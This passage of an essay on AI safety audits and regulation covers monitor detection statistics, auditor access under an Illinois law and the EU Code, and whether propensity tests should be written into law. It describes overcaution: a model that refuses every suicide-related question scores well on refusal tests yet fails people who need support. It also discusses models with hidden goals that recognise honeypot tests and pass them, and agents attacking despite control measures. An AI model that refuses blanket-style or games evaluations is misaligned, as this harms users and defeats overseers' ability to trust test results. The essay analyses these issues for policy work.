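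The claim about the monitor is similar. If the auditor plants 100 attacks and the monitor catches them all, the 95% lower bound on its detection rate is about 97%. The auditor would need 299 detections in a row to support the company's figure of 99%. Both results apply only to the kinds of attack the auditor thought of.

An auditor in Illinois would have a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company could require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. The law doesn't explicitly grant access to the model's weights or permission to train it, and an audit of compliance might not need either. If the company's framework promised a risk assessment and the company carried one out, the auditor could report compliance without deciding whether a rating of "very low" was correct.

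Outside evaluators can get much more access under the EU Code. Where appropriate, the developer must give them the model's internal activations, its written reasoning, relevant training data and a version with the fewest safety measures. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That is enough time to repeat a honeypot test, but probably not to build a realistic set of faulty models and audit them blind.

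Suppose two auditors have all this access and confirm every measurement, including the earlier control result that an attack by the agent would succeed about 0.75% of the time. If the first thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent will attack, she would put the risk from a single attack at 0.0075%. If the second thinks the chance is 30%, he would put it at about 0.23%. With a limit of 0.1%, the first would approve the agent and the second would refuse, based on the same test results.

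The auditor could therefore sign a statement that the tests ran as described, that the results held up within stated margins, and that the conclusion depends on a particular estimate of how likely an attack is. The Code would help with the last point because it requires developers to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. If the company wrote that a second honeypot failure would change its rating, the auditor would at least know what evidence would count against the rating.

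### Should the law require propensity tests?

The main worry about putting a particular test into law is that developers will train models to pass it, or models will learn to recognise it, while a pass still counts legally as evidence of safety. Suppose 5% of models have a hidden goal, and the test detects 60% of those models when lawmakers adopt it, with no false alarms. A pass then lowers the chance that a model has a hidden goal from 5% to about 2.1%. If later models recognise the test and the detection rate falls to 10%, the same certificate lowers the chance only to about 4.5%.

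Under Article 55, the Code is a stopgap until the EU publishes a harmonised standard. A developer that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. If the standard included a fixed honeypot test, passing the test would bring legal protection as well as good publicity.

Lawmakers might also choose the wrong measure. Business Standard, an Indian newspaper, describes a paper from November 2026 in which Anthropic criticises tests that count how often a model refuses harmful requests. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on such a test, and a law that set a minimum refusal rate would favour it, even though it could fail someone who needed support.

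AI models can change faster than the rules are updated. The Code took nine months to draft, and the experts who led work on its safety chapter recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates only in rare cases. OpenAI's models went from having little control over their written reasoning to having a great deal within about six months.

One argument for legal requirements is that without them, companies choose which tests to run and which results to publish. Barnett and Thiergart think developers should probably run evaluations even when nobody can justify the assumptions behind them, because the results are still informative. But they say developers shouldn't use those results to argue that a system is safe.

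The proposal to halt development when a developer can't justify its declared assumptions is much stricter than the view that imperfect tests are better than none. Nobody can yet rule out that the most capable models pass propensity tests because they recognise them as tests, so regulators who applied the proposal literally would have to halt any project whose safety case depended on such a test. If they accepted weak justifications to avoid that, the declarations could become a formality. Supporters of the proposal therefore have to be willing either to stop development or to require enough evidence from safeguards that the safety case doesn't depend on the model's good behaviour.

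Much of the disagreement is about how the law should treat a passed test. A failure can be useful evidence even when a pass isn't, so a law could make a failure trigger an investigation or stronger safeguards without treating a pass as permission to release. Developers would still want to avoid failing, but passing would no longer protect them from further questions. Regulators could also require developers' detection rates to be measured again each year, using planted faults the developers hadn't seen. The Code already lists model organisms among its examples of evaluation methods.

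The Code requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art" rather than naming a particular test. This lets the requirement change as models learn to recognise old tests, but it also lets a developer dispute what the state of the art was on the day of release. The regulator needs staff who can win that argument. The experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and urged the Commission to change its hiring rules so that it could compete with the UK's AI Security Institute for recruits.
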